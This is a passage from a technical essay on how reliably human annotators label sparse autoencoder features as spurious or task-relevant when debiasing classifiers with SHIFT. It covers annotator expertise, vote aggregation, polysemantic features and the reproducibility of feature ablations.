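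A cluster of disagreements can also come from missing knowledge, as with the slang in the study by Wang and Culotta. In that case, annotators need a glossary instead of a new rule. Their "cannot tell" answers and written descriptions should help show whether they lack knowledge or a rule. If both annotators describe the caregiving features in the same way but label them differently, the instructions need another sentence about caregiving. The researchers should then measure agreement on new features, because annotators who have discussed the pilot features already know what to answer.

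## Choosing annotators: expertise and number

Annotators need to know how SAE features behave, what the features mean for the task, and where the data came from. Even a good instruction sheet can't cover all of this, and few people know all three, so researchers have to choose whom to ask as well as how many.

### What each kind of expertise prevents

| Expertise in | What the annotator knows | Likely error without it |
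|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How features behave and what dashboards leave out | Misdescribing what activates the feature |
| The subject | What the concepts mean for the task | Removing real evidence, or keeping something that only accompanies it |
| The data | Where the examples came from and who labeled them | Missing a signal that comes from how the data was collected |

In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) give an example where interpretability expertise helps. A model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes had highlighted the word "and" as evidence of a wound infection after surgery. A token's activations also carry information from the surrounding text, and an SAE found a feature for poor wound healing in the activations for that "and". Someone new to language models might dismiss the highlighted word as noise.

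Judging the chest X-ray features in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) can require knowledge of medicine or of the dataset. One feature is active on images that show a line in the right jugular vein together with wires from earlier chest surgery. A layperson might see only bright streaks, while a clinician would recognize signs of treatment, which a classifier meant to detect disease perhaps shouldn't use. Another feature is active on X-rays with light and dark inverted. Anyone can learn to spot those, but only someone who knows the dataset could say whether, for example, one hospital supplied most of the inverted images and also most of the severe cases.

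Good records of each example's source can partly replace expertise in the data. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) describes another group's prostate cancer system, EXPOSE, which identifies sparse features associated with an image's source and suppresses them before predicting relapse. If researchers know the source of every example, a dashboard can show how often a feature is active for each source, so annotators don't have to guess.

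The *Bias in Bios* experiment had little need to recruit specialists. Most people know roughly what nurses and professors do, and the researchers who labeled the features understood SAEs and had selected the classifier's training biographies themselves. A team repairing a medical classifier would probably need several people to supply the medical knowledge, the understanding of SAEs, and the familiarity with the training data.

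### Do experts just use the scale differently?

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared raters with different levels of expertise in July 2026. The raters judged a chatbot's explanations of network parts. These were not SAE features but dimensions of a model that generates faces and filters of a small image classifier. For each network, nine evaluators scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness. The results, averaged over the seven qualities, were:

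| | Face generator | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, single rater | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Pairs with the same score | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Pairs within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Average score from beginners | 4.17 | 4.40 |
| Average score from intermediates | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| Average score from experts | 3.76 | 3.75 |

Chouman and colleagues argue that the coefficients are low because experts apply stricter standards, not because the raters disagree at random. They think the raters agree about which explanations are better, and they count scores within one point of each other as strong practical agreement.

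The published figures don't support this reading very well. Scores clustered around 4, so even unrelated ratings would usually be close. Suppose 30% of scores were 5, 43% were 4, 22% were 3 and 5% were 2, for an average of 3.98. Two people drawing scores at random from that distribution would match 33% of the time and be within one point of each other 80% of the time, at least as often as the real raters did.

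The gap between experts and beginners is also too small to explain the disagreement. For the face generator, 46.3% of pairs differed by one point and 21.6% by at least two, so the average squared difference was at least $0.463 + 4 \times 0.216 = 1.33$. If the nine evaluators were evenly split among the three levels of expertise, differences between levels would account for about 0.10 (7%) of this. For the image classifier, the share would be about 12%. Removing these differences would raise both intraclass correlations only to about 0.07.

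Chouman and colleagues also report Kendall's W, which measures how similarly the raters ranked the seven qualities. It ignores any constant difference in strictness, so it should be high if the raters differ mainly in strictness. W was 0.260 for the face generator and 0.083 for the classifier, compared with an average of 0.11 for nine random rankings.

A more plausible reason is that the explanations differed so little in quality that even careful raters would have low coefficients. The intraclass correlation implies that the explanations' underlying quality had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, compared with about 0.8 points for different raters' scores of the same explanation. But the small variation in quality doesn't explain why more than a fifth of pairs were at least two points apart. Most of that disagreement must have come from individual differences or noise unrelated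 to the three levels of expertise.

Researchers who want to compare annotators should therefore include some clearly good and clearly bad items. Differences in strictness can still matter if a cut-off turns scores into labels. With a pass mark of 4, the average beginner would have accepted an explanation of the face generator and the average expert would have rejected it.

### When domain experts judge the features

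Few published studies ask domain experts to judge SAE features, and even fewer report how well the experts agree. Yeo, Kang and colleagues did both in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026). They trained SAEs on models that predict outcomes such as death or readmission from intensive-care records. A language model labeled each feature with a clinical concept, and four clinicians rated 30 of the labels. The average ratings were high, from 4.07 to 4.40, but weighted kappa was only 0.11 to 0.47.

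The two SAE researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.841 when they rated the plausibility of descriptions. This is not good evidence that interpretability researchers agree better than clinicians, because the two samples differed. Liu and colleagues deliberately varied theirs, while the clinicians seem to have found most of their labels plausible. As in the chatbot study, a high coefficient is hard to get when most items deserve similar scores. The clinicians may also have disagreed more, but both groups would need to rate the same features for a fair comparison.

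Medical training doesn't guarantee that people can recognize a feature's pattern. Wu and colleagues showed a physician and a medical trainee five tokens in context, four of which strongly activated the same feature, and asked them to find the odd one out. The experts were right 49% of the time for one type of SAE and 56% for another, where guessing would give 20%. But they scored 44% on features from a random baseline. With 100 questions per method, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the test provides only weak evidence that the SAE features were clearer than the baseline's. The published scores combine the two experts' answers and don't show how often they agreed.

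Other researchers avoid showing experts the features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) relies on automated interpretation. Zafeiriou and colleagues used outlines that panels of three pathologists had drawn around structures in prostate tissue. They trained their SAE to predict what share of the panel had marked each spot, which gave names to 69 of its 2,048 features. Removing the features named for a cancer pattern eliminated 49% to 98% of the system's predictions of that pattern.

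This approach has an advantage because the pathologists judged tissue, which they know how to read, and the training kept their disagreements instead of replacing them with a majority label. For *Bias in Bios*, annotators could highlight the words that count as evidence of a profession, and software could find the matching features. But this method can only find concepts that someone thought to mark, while SHIFT is also supposed to catch unexpected signals.

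None of these experts decided whether a feature was spurious. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), a radiologist came somewhat closer by specifying which of 11 findings bear on which of six diagnoses. The paper describes relying on one person as a limitation, but a less serious one because the findings are standard and radiologists normally report alone. However, the fact that radiologists report alone is not evidence that two of them would link the same findings to the same diagnoses.

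Experts can agree on what to keep or exclude. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), two pathologists independently decided which of 6,356 questions about pathology images to keep in a test set. They agreed on 94.2%, with a kappa of 0.851, even though they excluded nearly three-quarters of the questions. Agreement on the rarer decision, to keep a question, was 0.89.

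Annotators' seniority may affect agreement less than how clearly the criterion is defined. *CheXthought* (2026) compared radiologists who read the same chest X-rays. Fleiss' kappa was 0.68 for second-year residents and 0.79 for fully qualified staff, with the groups in between at 0.73 to 0.75. Kappa varied much more between findings, from 0.92 for a collapsed lung to 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.23 for a mixed category of conditions around the lungs. Some of that range may come from the prevalence effect, but the paper points out that the findings with the lowest agreement have composite or subjective criteria. Judgments of task relevance often have such criteria too, so a SHIFT team would probably gain more from a precise criterion than from replacing competent annotators with more senior ones.

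### How much a majority vote helps

Researchers often handle annotators' errors by asking several people and taking the majority label, as Singla and Feizi did with five crowd workers per neuron. If each of five annotators is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, then the majority is right with probability:

$$P = p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

The terms cover the cases where five, four and three annotators are right. For $p = 0.8$, they add up to $0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205$, or about 94%. For $p = 0.6$, the total is only 68%. "Right" here means the label that the designer would choose after seeing all the evidence. The same calculation for other numbers of annotators gives:

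| Annotators | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 27% |

Extra annotators are most useful when each is already fairly accurate. A majority vote among five people who are each right 80% of the time is about as accurate as one among nearly 60 people who are each right 60% of the time. If people are usually wrong about a feature, a majority vote will be wrong more often than a single annotator. Training annotators to read the dashboards is therefore often more useful than hiring more of them.

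### Noisy crowds and Bayesian aggregation

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how often crowd workers make mistakes. They chose five neurons with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine workers say whether the concept was present in each of 300 images. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. The majority answer of five independent workers with that error rate would be correct 98% of the time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant to a task is harder than recognizing an unambiguous concept in an image.

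Oikarinen and colleagues combined the votes with Bayes' rule instead of simply counting them. The method starts from a prior probability $\pi$ that the concept is present. If $\eta$ is the workers' error rate, and $y$ of them answer yes and $n$ answer no, the odds become:

$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}$$

At an error rate of 13%, each extra vote for a label multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. In *Beyond Top Activations*, the CVPR 2026 version of this work, Bayesian aggregation cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

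The earlier version reports a saving of about fivefold. The researchers took a different prior for each image from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text. When they used the same prior for every image, the Bayesian method performed about as well as a majority vote, so most of the benefit came from SigLIP's estimates rather than from a better way of counting human votes.

A SHIFT team could likewise use a language model's estimate of each feature's relevance as the prior. This might save a lot of work, but the resulting labels would no longer be purely human. If two annotators' votes were each combined with the same prior, the prior alone would make their final labels agree more often, so researchers should calculate agreement from the original votes.

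A prior based on prevalence has a different problem. If 43 of 46 features are spurious, as Marks and colleagues judged for Gemma, the odds that a feature is spurious start at about 14 to 1. When an annotator with a 13% error rate calls a feature relevant, the odds fall only to about 2 to 1, and the method still labels it spurious. A single annotator could therefore never prevent a feature's removal, which is bad if the few relevant features are the ones the classifier needs.

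### When annotators share the same mistake

Majority voting and this form of Bayesian aggregation both assume that annotators make their errors independently. People with the same training, reading the same dashboard, often won't. Suppose each annotator is still right 80% of the time, but half of the errors are shared. On 10% of the features, everyone makes the same mistake, while on the other 90%, errors are independent:

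| | All errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 82% | 100% |
| A majority of five is right | 94% | 89% | 80% |

Agreement rises as the majority label gets less accurate. In the middle column, the majority is right at most 90% of the time, however many people vote. Annotators can therefore agree often and still produce mediocre labels.

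In the study by Marks and colleagues, the crowd raters who overlooked grammar shared a mistake of this kind. They all came from one online community, and Marks and colleagues expected a random sample of people to vary more.

People who know less about language models would probably make more random errors, which using more annotators could average out. But their labels might also vary because they disagree about what a classifier should be allowed to use, and then a majority vote would only show which view was more common in the group. Choosing annotators with similar backgrounds can hide both problems, and agreement among them is only evidence about people with those backgrounds.

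Experts can also agree because they share the same mistakes. Two SAE researchers who learned to read dashboards from the same papers may overlook the same things, and two clinicians may share a mistaken idea of how a hospital collected its data. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) had four pathologists label real and computer-generated tissue images, and sensibly treated agreement as evidence that the pathologists interpreted the images consistently, not that the model was right.

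Expert agreement probably reflects greater accuracy in some cases. In *CheXthought*, the fully qualified radiologists agreed better with the trainees (0.75 to 0.77) than groups of trainees agreed with one another (0.70 to 0.73). This suggests that the qualified radiologists made fewer random errors. If they had only shared habits that the trainees lacked, they should have agreed with one another but not especially well with the trainees. However, this comparison can't reveal mistakes that everyone shares.

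Annotators who discuss features before labeling them also lose their independence. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, two authors inspected 30 features per SAE together. They may have caught some of each other's mistakes, but they produced one set of judgments, so they count as a single rater in any agreement calculation.

For SHIFT, researchers should recruit annotators who are likely to make different mistakes, and have them label the features separately. For a nurse classifier, an interpretability researcher and a practicing nurse would probably agree less often than two interpretability researchers would, but when they did agree, there would be less reason to suspect that both had made the same mistake.

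## Features with several meanings

Careful annotators with the same instructions can still disagree about a polysemantic feature. If a feature responds to both something relevant and something spurious, neither label fully describes it, and each annotator has to decide which part to base the label on. Nobody appears to have measured how often this causes disagreement between annotators of SAE features. The argument that it does is based on arithmetic and on studies of neurons.

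### One feature, three rules

Suppose a feature in the nurse-or-professor classifier is active on female pronouns in 60% of its examples and on nursing words such as "RN" in the other 40%. The feature is invented. Annotators who notice both parts could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it if any part is relevant | Relevant | Nursing words are evidence of profession |
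| Go by the majority of examples | Spurious | Most examples are pronouns |
| Go by the strongest examples | Either | It depends on which words activate the feature more |

Suppose 60% of a feature's examples are pronouns and 40% are nursing words, but nursing words activate it twice as strongly. The ten strongest examples might then all be nursing words, and an annotator who relies on them would keep the feature without ever seeing a pronoun. The "majority" meaning is also ambiguous, because pronouns make up most of the examples but nursing words account for $0.8/(0.6+0.8)$, or 57%, of the total activation.

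The instruction sheet for this classifier includes a test for features that respond to both work and gender. The annotator changes "she" to "he" and checks whether the feature stays active. The test works when both signals affect the same example, but for this feature the result depends on which example the annotator tests. Changing the pronoun makes the feature inactive on "She moved to Ohio", but it stays active on "RN" whatever the pronoun.

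The strongest examples are probably less misleading for learned features than for neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with features from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn a sparse imitation of one of a model's layers, and tested how distinguishable each unit's examples are. On the strongest examples alone, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the examples came from the whole range of activation, the neurons' scores fell noticeably by comparison, and their weaker activations formed several coherent clusters. An annotator who saw only the strongest examples would have thought many of these neurons had one meaning.

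### Different samples, different labels

Two annotators can also follow the same rule and reach different labels because they saw different examples. In a random sample of five from the invented feature, the chance that nursing words are in the majority is:

$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 = 0.317$$

If each annotator gets a separate sample and goes by the majority, they disagree with probability $2 \times 0.317 \times 0.683$, or 43%. If they keep the feature whenever they see anything relevant, they disagree only when exactly one of them sees no nursing words. Each misses them with probability $0.6^5$, or 7.8%, so they disagree 14% of the time. Larger samples help one rule much more than the other:

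| Examples per annotator | Disagreement, going by the majority | Disagreement, keeping if any part is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 14% |
| 15 | 34% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 26% | Under 0.001% |

The majority rule improves slowly because 60% is close to half. The other rule soon becomes very consistent, but annotators using it will keep too many features, because almost any feature will show something relevant given enough examples.

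Giving both annotators the same five examples removes this disagreement but doesn't fix its cause. Most of the five examples would still be about nursing 32% of the time, and both annotators would then choose the same label, even though the full set of examples contradicts it.

The source of the examples can matter more than their number. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each set looked like clear evidence for one concept. Across four text collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per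 neuron.

When annotators reported a pattern among a neuron's top ten sentences, it covered 6.8 of the ten on average. One annotator might treat the rest as noise, while another might look for a second meaning in them. Bolukbasi and colleagues also point out that a direction combining ten concepts could have one top sentence for each, in which case annotators would see no pattern.

### How gender and profession can share a feature

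SAEs are supposed to separate meanings that neurons mix, but training does not guarantee that they do. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that SAEs with the best possible balance of sparsity and accuracy are routinely polysemantic. In its toy model, the amount of mixing depends predictably on how often concepts occur together.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe one way a feature can come to have several meanings. They created data from two concepts, with the second occurring only alongside the first, and trained an SAE with room for a single feature. The feature pointed mainly toward the first concept but included a component of the second, about a quarter as large, because this mixture reduced the SAE's reconstruction error more than a clean feature would have. When the two concepts were merely correlated, the mixing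 disappeared if the penalty on activity was strong enough or if the SAE had room for both.

Real SAEs almost certainly have fewer features than the model has concepts. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B and found signs of hedging in all of them, though far more in those with 4,096 features or fewer. The Gemma SAEs used for SHIFT have 16,384 features.

In general text, words about nursing probably occur near "she" more often than near "he", so an SAE might add a slight female component to its nursing feature. Both annotators would see nursing words on the dashboard and agree to keep the feature, and SHIFT would then fail to remove some of the gender information from the classifier. Only heavier mixing, like that in the invented feature, would be visible enough to make the annotators disagree.

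### Entangled concepts and unreadable patterns

A feature with a single meaning is easy to confuse with a polysemantic one if that meaning is evidence of both the task label and a spurious attribute. Suppose a classifier must separate actors from directors, and one of its features is active only on the word "actress". This feature is evidence of both profession and gender. One annotator keeps it because "actress" names the job, and another removes it because the classifier could use it to treat women differently.

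Features with several meanings probably exist in real dictionaries. In the annotations that Marks and colleagues released, nine features have the label "singular gendered animate nouns". That category would include both "actress" and "husband", but only "actress" names a job.

Some features are unreadable, meaning that annotators cannot describe what they respond to. Marks and colleagues show a neuron that is positive on tokens starting with a capital letter and negative on many other tokens with no theme they could find. Some unreadable units may have too many meanings to recognize. Marks and colleagues found that the neurons most responsible for predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession, so even a perfectly informed annotator would have had trouble labeling them as spurious or task-relevant.

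| | Polysemantic feature | Entangled concept | Unreadable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pronouns and nursing words | "Actress" | The capital-letter neuron |
| Do annotators describe it alike? | If both notice every meaning | Yes | No |
| Why they disagree | They count different parts | They have different views of what the classifier may use | They guess |
| Do more examples help? | Usually | No | Sometimes |
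| What else helps | A separate label for each meaning | A rule for gendered job titles | An option to decline |

Researchers should find out which case they have before they try to reduce disagreement, because longer dashboards would not help annotators agree on "actress", and a rule about job titles would not help them agree on the capital-letter neuron.

### What exclusions do to agreement

Marks and colleagues gave up on labeling neurons. They left Gemma's start-of-text features out of annotation and ablation, and out of a comparison that used labeled data instead of human judgment to choose what to remove. They don't report how many of these features there were.

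Such exclusions usually make annotators look more consistent. Take the worked examples with an invented second annotator, and add 12 unreadable features to each list. If both annotators toss a coin for each of these, they will on average both keep three, both remove three, and disagree about six:

| | Pythia | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement with the unreadable features | 0.87 | 0.83 |
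| Observed agreement without them | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Cohen's kappa with the unreadable features | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Cohen's kappa without them | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Observed agreement rises for both Pythia and Gemma after the exclusion. Kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.80 for Pythia but falls slightly for Gemma. It falls because the coin tosses had made the two labels more balanced, which reduced the agreement expected by chance. Readers therefore can't correct for an exclusion by assuming that it always raises kappa.

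Leaving out unreadable features is still sensible, because a random label is useless. The resulting agreement figure applies only to features that somebody could read. Having each annotator decide separately which features are unreadable would be more informative, since two people may disagree about this.

Excluding polysemantic features is harder to defend, because annotators can interpret them. *SAEVerbalizer* describes a filter in which a language model judges whether each feature is monosemantic, with instructions to reject any feature whose highlighted words have unrelated meanings, even if the surrounding passages look similar. This is reasonable for a project that needs clean examples. But if researchers filtered a SHIFT list this way before measuring agreement, they would remove the invented feature and every feature like it.

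### What the released annotations show

Marks and colleagues released the largest public set of human-written descriptions of SAE features, but its 722 features share only 235 labels, and 101 of the features are labeled "plural nouns". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (May 2026) reanalyzed the set and found that a label leaves about seven candidate features on average.

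Descriptive collision, the paper's term for many features sharing one description, is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has many meanings. The two can occur together. The optional notes beside the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts, coding and multiple languages. Someone who reads only the label would remove all 101 features from a classifier of professors and nurses, but someone who also reads the note "scientific contexts" might keep that feature as evidence of an academic career.

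Of the 70 notes, 39 are hedged, and these cover about 5% of all the features. This probably underestimates the share of features whose labels fit only partly, since writing a note was optional. The features with hedged notes may not all be polysemantic. One described as "mostly" active on plural nouns may have a second meaning, or it may just miss some plurals.

The annotator who wrote "not sure if spurious" used the rest of the note to describe where the nouns occur, mainly as objects in prepositional phrases. The doubt was therefore probably about whether the feature depends on that position or the examples just happened to share it, not about the feature's relevance to gender or profession.

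The reanalysis contains a counting error or an unexplained step. It lists 470 annotated features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, and reports removing one duplicate, which should leave 746 features, but it gives the total as 722. The missing 24 are about 3% of the features, too few to change the overall results, but a recount would be sensible before reusing the data.

None of this measures disagreement between people. With one description per feature, the repeated labels and hedges show only that the descriptions are imprecise.

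### Is there evidence that these features divide annotators?

The study of BERT comes closest, because two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and decided whether it contained a pattern. They did not know whether the sentences were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the model's activations, or ten sentences drawn at random. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts:

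| Source of the sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Split | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 0.70 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | −0.10 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0.14 |

Annotators clearly disagreed most when there was no pattern to find. The evidence for a difference between neurons and random directions is much weaker. Two splits out of 25 against six out of 33 could easily be chance, and the negative kappa is largely due to the prevalence effect, since the annotators never agreed that a random direction had no pattern. Neurons and random directions also both changed their apparent meaning from one text collection to another, so comparing them doesn't show how features with one meaning differ from features with several.

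The same study shows that people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction, and two others recorded fewer than 0.6. If SAE annotators differ as much, one of them will find second meanings in features that another thinks have only one. However, the six annotators looked at different numbers of directions, so some may have had easier material.

Guo and colleagues report a low kappa for "other", their category for features with no consistent pattern. A feature with two unrelated meanings would probably go there, so the low kappa may be another hint that annotators agree less on such features. But unreadable features would go there too, and a rare category tends to have a low kappa anyway. Liu and colleagues don't appear to report agreement separately for features with one meaning and those with several.

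Vision research has much more data, but nobody seems to have used it to study how well annotators agree on features with several meanings. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) had three crowd workers describe each of about 20,000 neurons by saying what highlighted regions in 15 images had in common. One neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, and the automated system trained on these descriptions missed the cupcakes.

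*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) later found that using the single word "depictions" for every neuron matched the workers' descriptions better than any real method did. The paper hypothesizes that this was due to noise and disagreement among the workers. Two people can also describe the same thing in different words, and a measure of textual similarity may score such descriptions too low.

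The link between polysemanticity and disagreement over relevance is plausible but inferred. As a first test, researchers could use the vision data to check whether neurons with more varied images also receive more varied descriptions. For SHIFT, they could have two people label features with one clear meaning and features with two, then compare how often the two people disagree on each group.

### Labeling mixed features

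The most direct remedy is to label each meaning separately. For the invented feature, two annotators would almost certainly agree that the pronouns are spurious and the nursing words are relevant. The designer can then decide once, for the whole list, how to treat features with both spurious and relevant meanings, after considering how removing them would affect the classifier.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method for finding a feature's separate meanings. PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the feature's activations, sorts them into five clusters by similarity, and has a language model describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are alike, the feature probably has one meaning. For one neuron that earlier work had listed as possibly monosemantic, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

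PRISM works less well on SAE features than on neurons. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of its five descriptions scored 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, but 0.57 and 0.54 for two sets of SAE features. Because PRISM clusters whole passages, it may also group them by topic and overlook grammar. For a SHIFT list of a few dozen features, people could sort the examples by their highlighted words instead.

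To test PRISM, one of its creators described the clusters for six features and rated how polysemantic each feature was. The ratings correlated highly with the automatic scores, but the paper calls this a complex task for humans. The test had only one rater, so it didn't measure whether a second person would have found the same features polysemantic.

Annotators should also check which meanings occur in the task data. A feature that is 60% pronouns in general web text might be 95% pronouns in biographies, so it would effectively have one meaning for this classifier. Each meaning's effect on the classifier is an even better guide than its number of examples. Marks and colleagues already estimate each feature's effect token by token before adding up the results, so they could total the effects for pronouns and nursing words separately. If nearly all of the effect came from pronouns, an annotator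 would have little reason to keep the feature for its nursing words.

Annotators need a "mixed" label so that they can record both meanings instead of having to choose "relevant" or "spurious". The label should have a threshold, such as at least two examples of each meaning out of ten. The invented feature would meet that threshold in 95% of random samples, so two annotators with separate samples would both choose "mixed" about 91% of the time. But no threshold works for every feature. If the second meaning made up only 15% of the examples, the two annotators would disagree about half the time.

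Researchers should decide before annotation starts whether to keep or remove mixed features, and should report agreement on both the three labels and the final decisions to keep or remove. If all mixed features are removed, the labels "mixed" and "spurious" lead to the same decision, so only the agreement on the three labels will show when annotators disagreed about which of the two applied.

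## From one researcher's labels to a reproducible ablation

Removing the features that one person labels as spurious can repair a classifier, but that doesn't show that a second person would have picked the same features. On *Bias in Bios*, very different label sets lead to similar accuracy, so SHIFT's success there is weak evidence that its labels are reproducible.

### The case for a single label set

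Marks and colleagues tested their labels on the balanced biographies, where gender no longer predicts profession. The table gives the percentage of professions each classifier got right, along with its accuracy on the worst of the four groups (male and female nurses and professors):

| | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
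| Random features removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Features chosen with gender labels removed | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

For the fourth row, the researchers used the balanced data to find which listed features contributed most to predicting gender. They then removed the top 55 for Pythia and the top 43 for Gemma, as many as SHIFT had removed. Without the balanced data, SHIFT's human judges matched this selection on Pythia and came fairly close on Gemma. Removing random features had no effect. After retraining, both classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data.

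This is strong evidence for the limited claim that these particular removals worked. The biographies come with recorded professions, so establishing this doesn't require a second annotator.

Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT finds the best features to remove, or nearly the best, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because selecting features with gender labels doesn't give an upper limit on accuracy. That selection uses only each feature's effect on gender, not its effect on profession, and on Pythia its worst-group accuracy is 13 points below SHIFT's.

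The gap on Gemma is also larger than it looks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, express such results as a share of the possible improvement:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy on profession, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of the classifier trained on balanced data. By this measure, both selections achieve 86% of the possible improvement on Pythia. On Gemma, SHIFT achieves 30% and the selection made with gender labels achieves 48%.

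### What the controls leave open

The researchers already knew that gender was the unwanted signal, and it was easy to see. Marks and colleagues note that many of the Pythia features detect gendered pronouns or names, while only a few concern professions. An annotator could have produced a similar list by removing every feature that wasn't about nursing, medicine or academia.

SHIFT also removed nearly every feature on the list, so an obvious control would be to remove the whole list, but the published comparison doesn't include this. On Gemma, the control would remove only three more features than SHIFT did. Accuracy would probably fall at first, because those three features presumably help the classifier recognize professions. After retraining, however, the control might do as well as SHIFT, because the Gemma SAEs contain roughly a million other features and the retrained linear layer could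 use some of them to recognize professions. If it did, the human labels would have added little to the automated search for influential features.

The random control doesn't test the human labels either. The Pythia experiment used 16 SAEs with 32,768 features each, about 524,000 in total. If the researchers drew 55 features from all of these, as their description suggests, only about one draw in 140 would include any of the 67 on the list. The result confirms that most features have little effect on this classifier. A better control would remove 55 of the 67 features at random. On average, this would keep only two of the 12 features that the researchers chose to keep, so a much lower accuracy would show that their choices mattered.

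### Different labels, similar accuracy

The critical follow-up to SHIFT, posted on the Alignment Forum, reran the Pythia ablation, removing the 10 embedding-level features and the other 45 separately. Removing either group alone, without retraining, gave nearly as high an overall accuracy as removing both. Karvonen and colleagues report almost the same figures, 86% for the embedding features and 84% for the rest.

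To see what this means for agreement, imagine that each group came from a separate annotator who kept everything else on the list:

| Features removed | Accuracy on profession | Worst group | Agreement with the SHIFT labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% | | |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% | 0.85 | 0.62 |

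An annotator who removed only the ten embedding features would disagree with the original labels on two-thirds of the list, but the classifier would lose less than three points of accuracy. An annotator who removed the other 45 would agree with the original labels far more often, but worst-group accuracy would be 17.5 points lower. The two annotators would have removed no features in common, yet their classifiers' overall accuracy would differ by less than two points.

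Annotators could therefore disagree about many labels on this list without much effect on the headline result, so a good result can't show that the labels are reproducible. High agreement doesn't guarantee a good result either, because kappa counts every feature equally, while a few features influence the classifier much more than the rest.

Removing the embedding features alone improves accuracy by 23.7 points, and removing the others alone improves it by about 22, but removing both improves it by only 26.6. The two sets are probably redundant because information about a pronoun enters the model at the embedding layer and later features carry it forward. Removing that information at either stage therefore produces much of the improvement.

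The replication also tested a much simpler remedy that didn't use an SAE. The researchers deleted gendered pronouns and titles from the ambiguous biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. It reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. This classifier used an earlier layer than the original did. At the original layer, accuracy was 86.5%.

Two people could apply that word list and get identical results, so it is far more reproducible than 67 separate judgments. But the researchers had to know that gender was the problem before they could write the list. SHIFT is supposed to reveal signals that nobody suspected. That ability would be a good reason to accept less reproducible labels, but this experiment didn't test it.

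### When one disputed label matters

The Gemma results give a rough idea of how much a few labels can matter. SHIFT and the selection made with gender labels each removed 43 of the same 46 features and kept three, so they differed on at most six features. That produced a difference of 4.8 points in overall accuracy and 6.7 points in worst-group accuracy. If only one of the three kept features differed, two disputed labels would account for the whole difference in accuracy.

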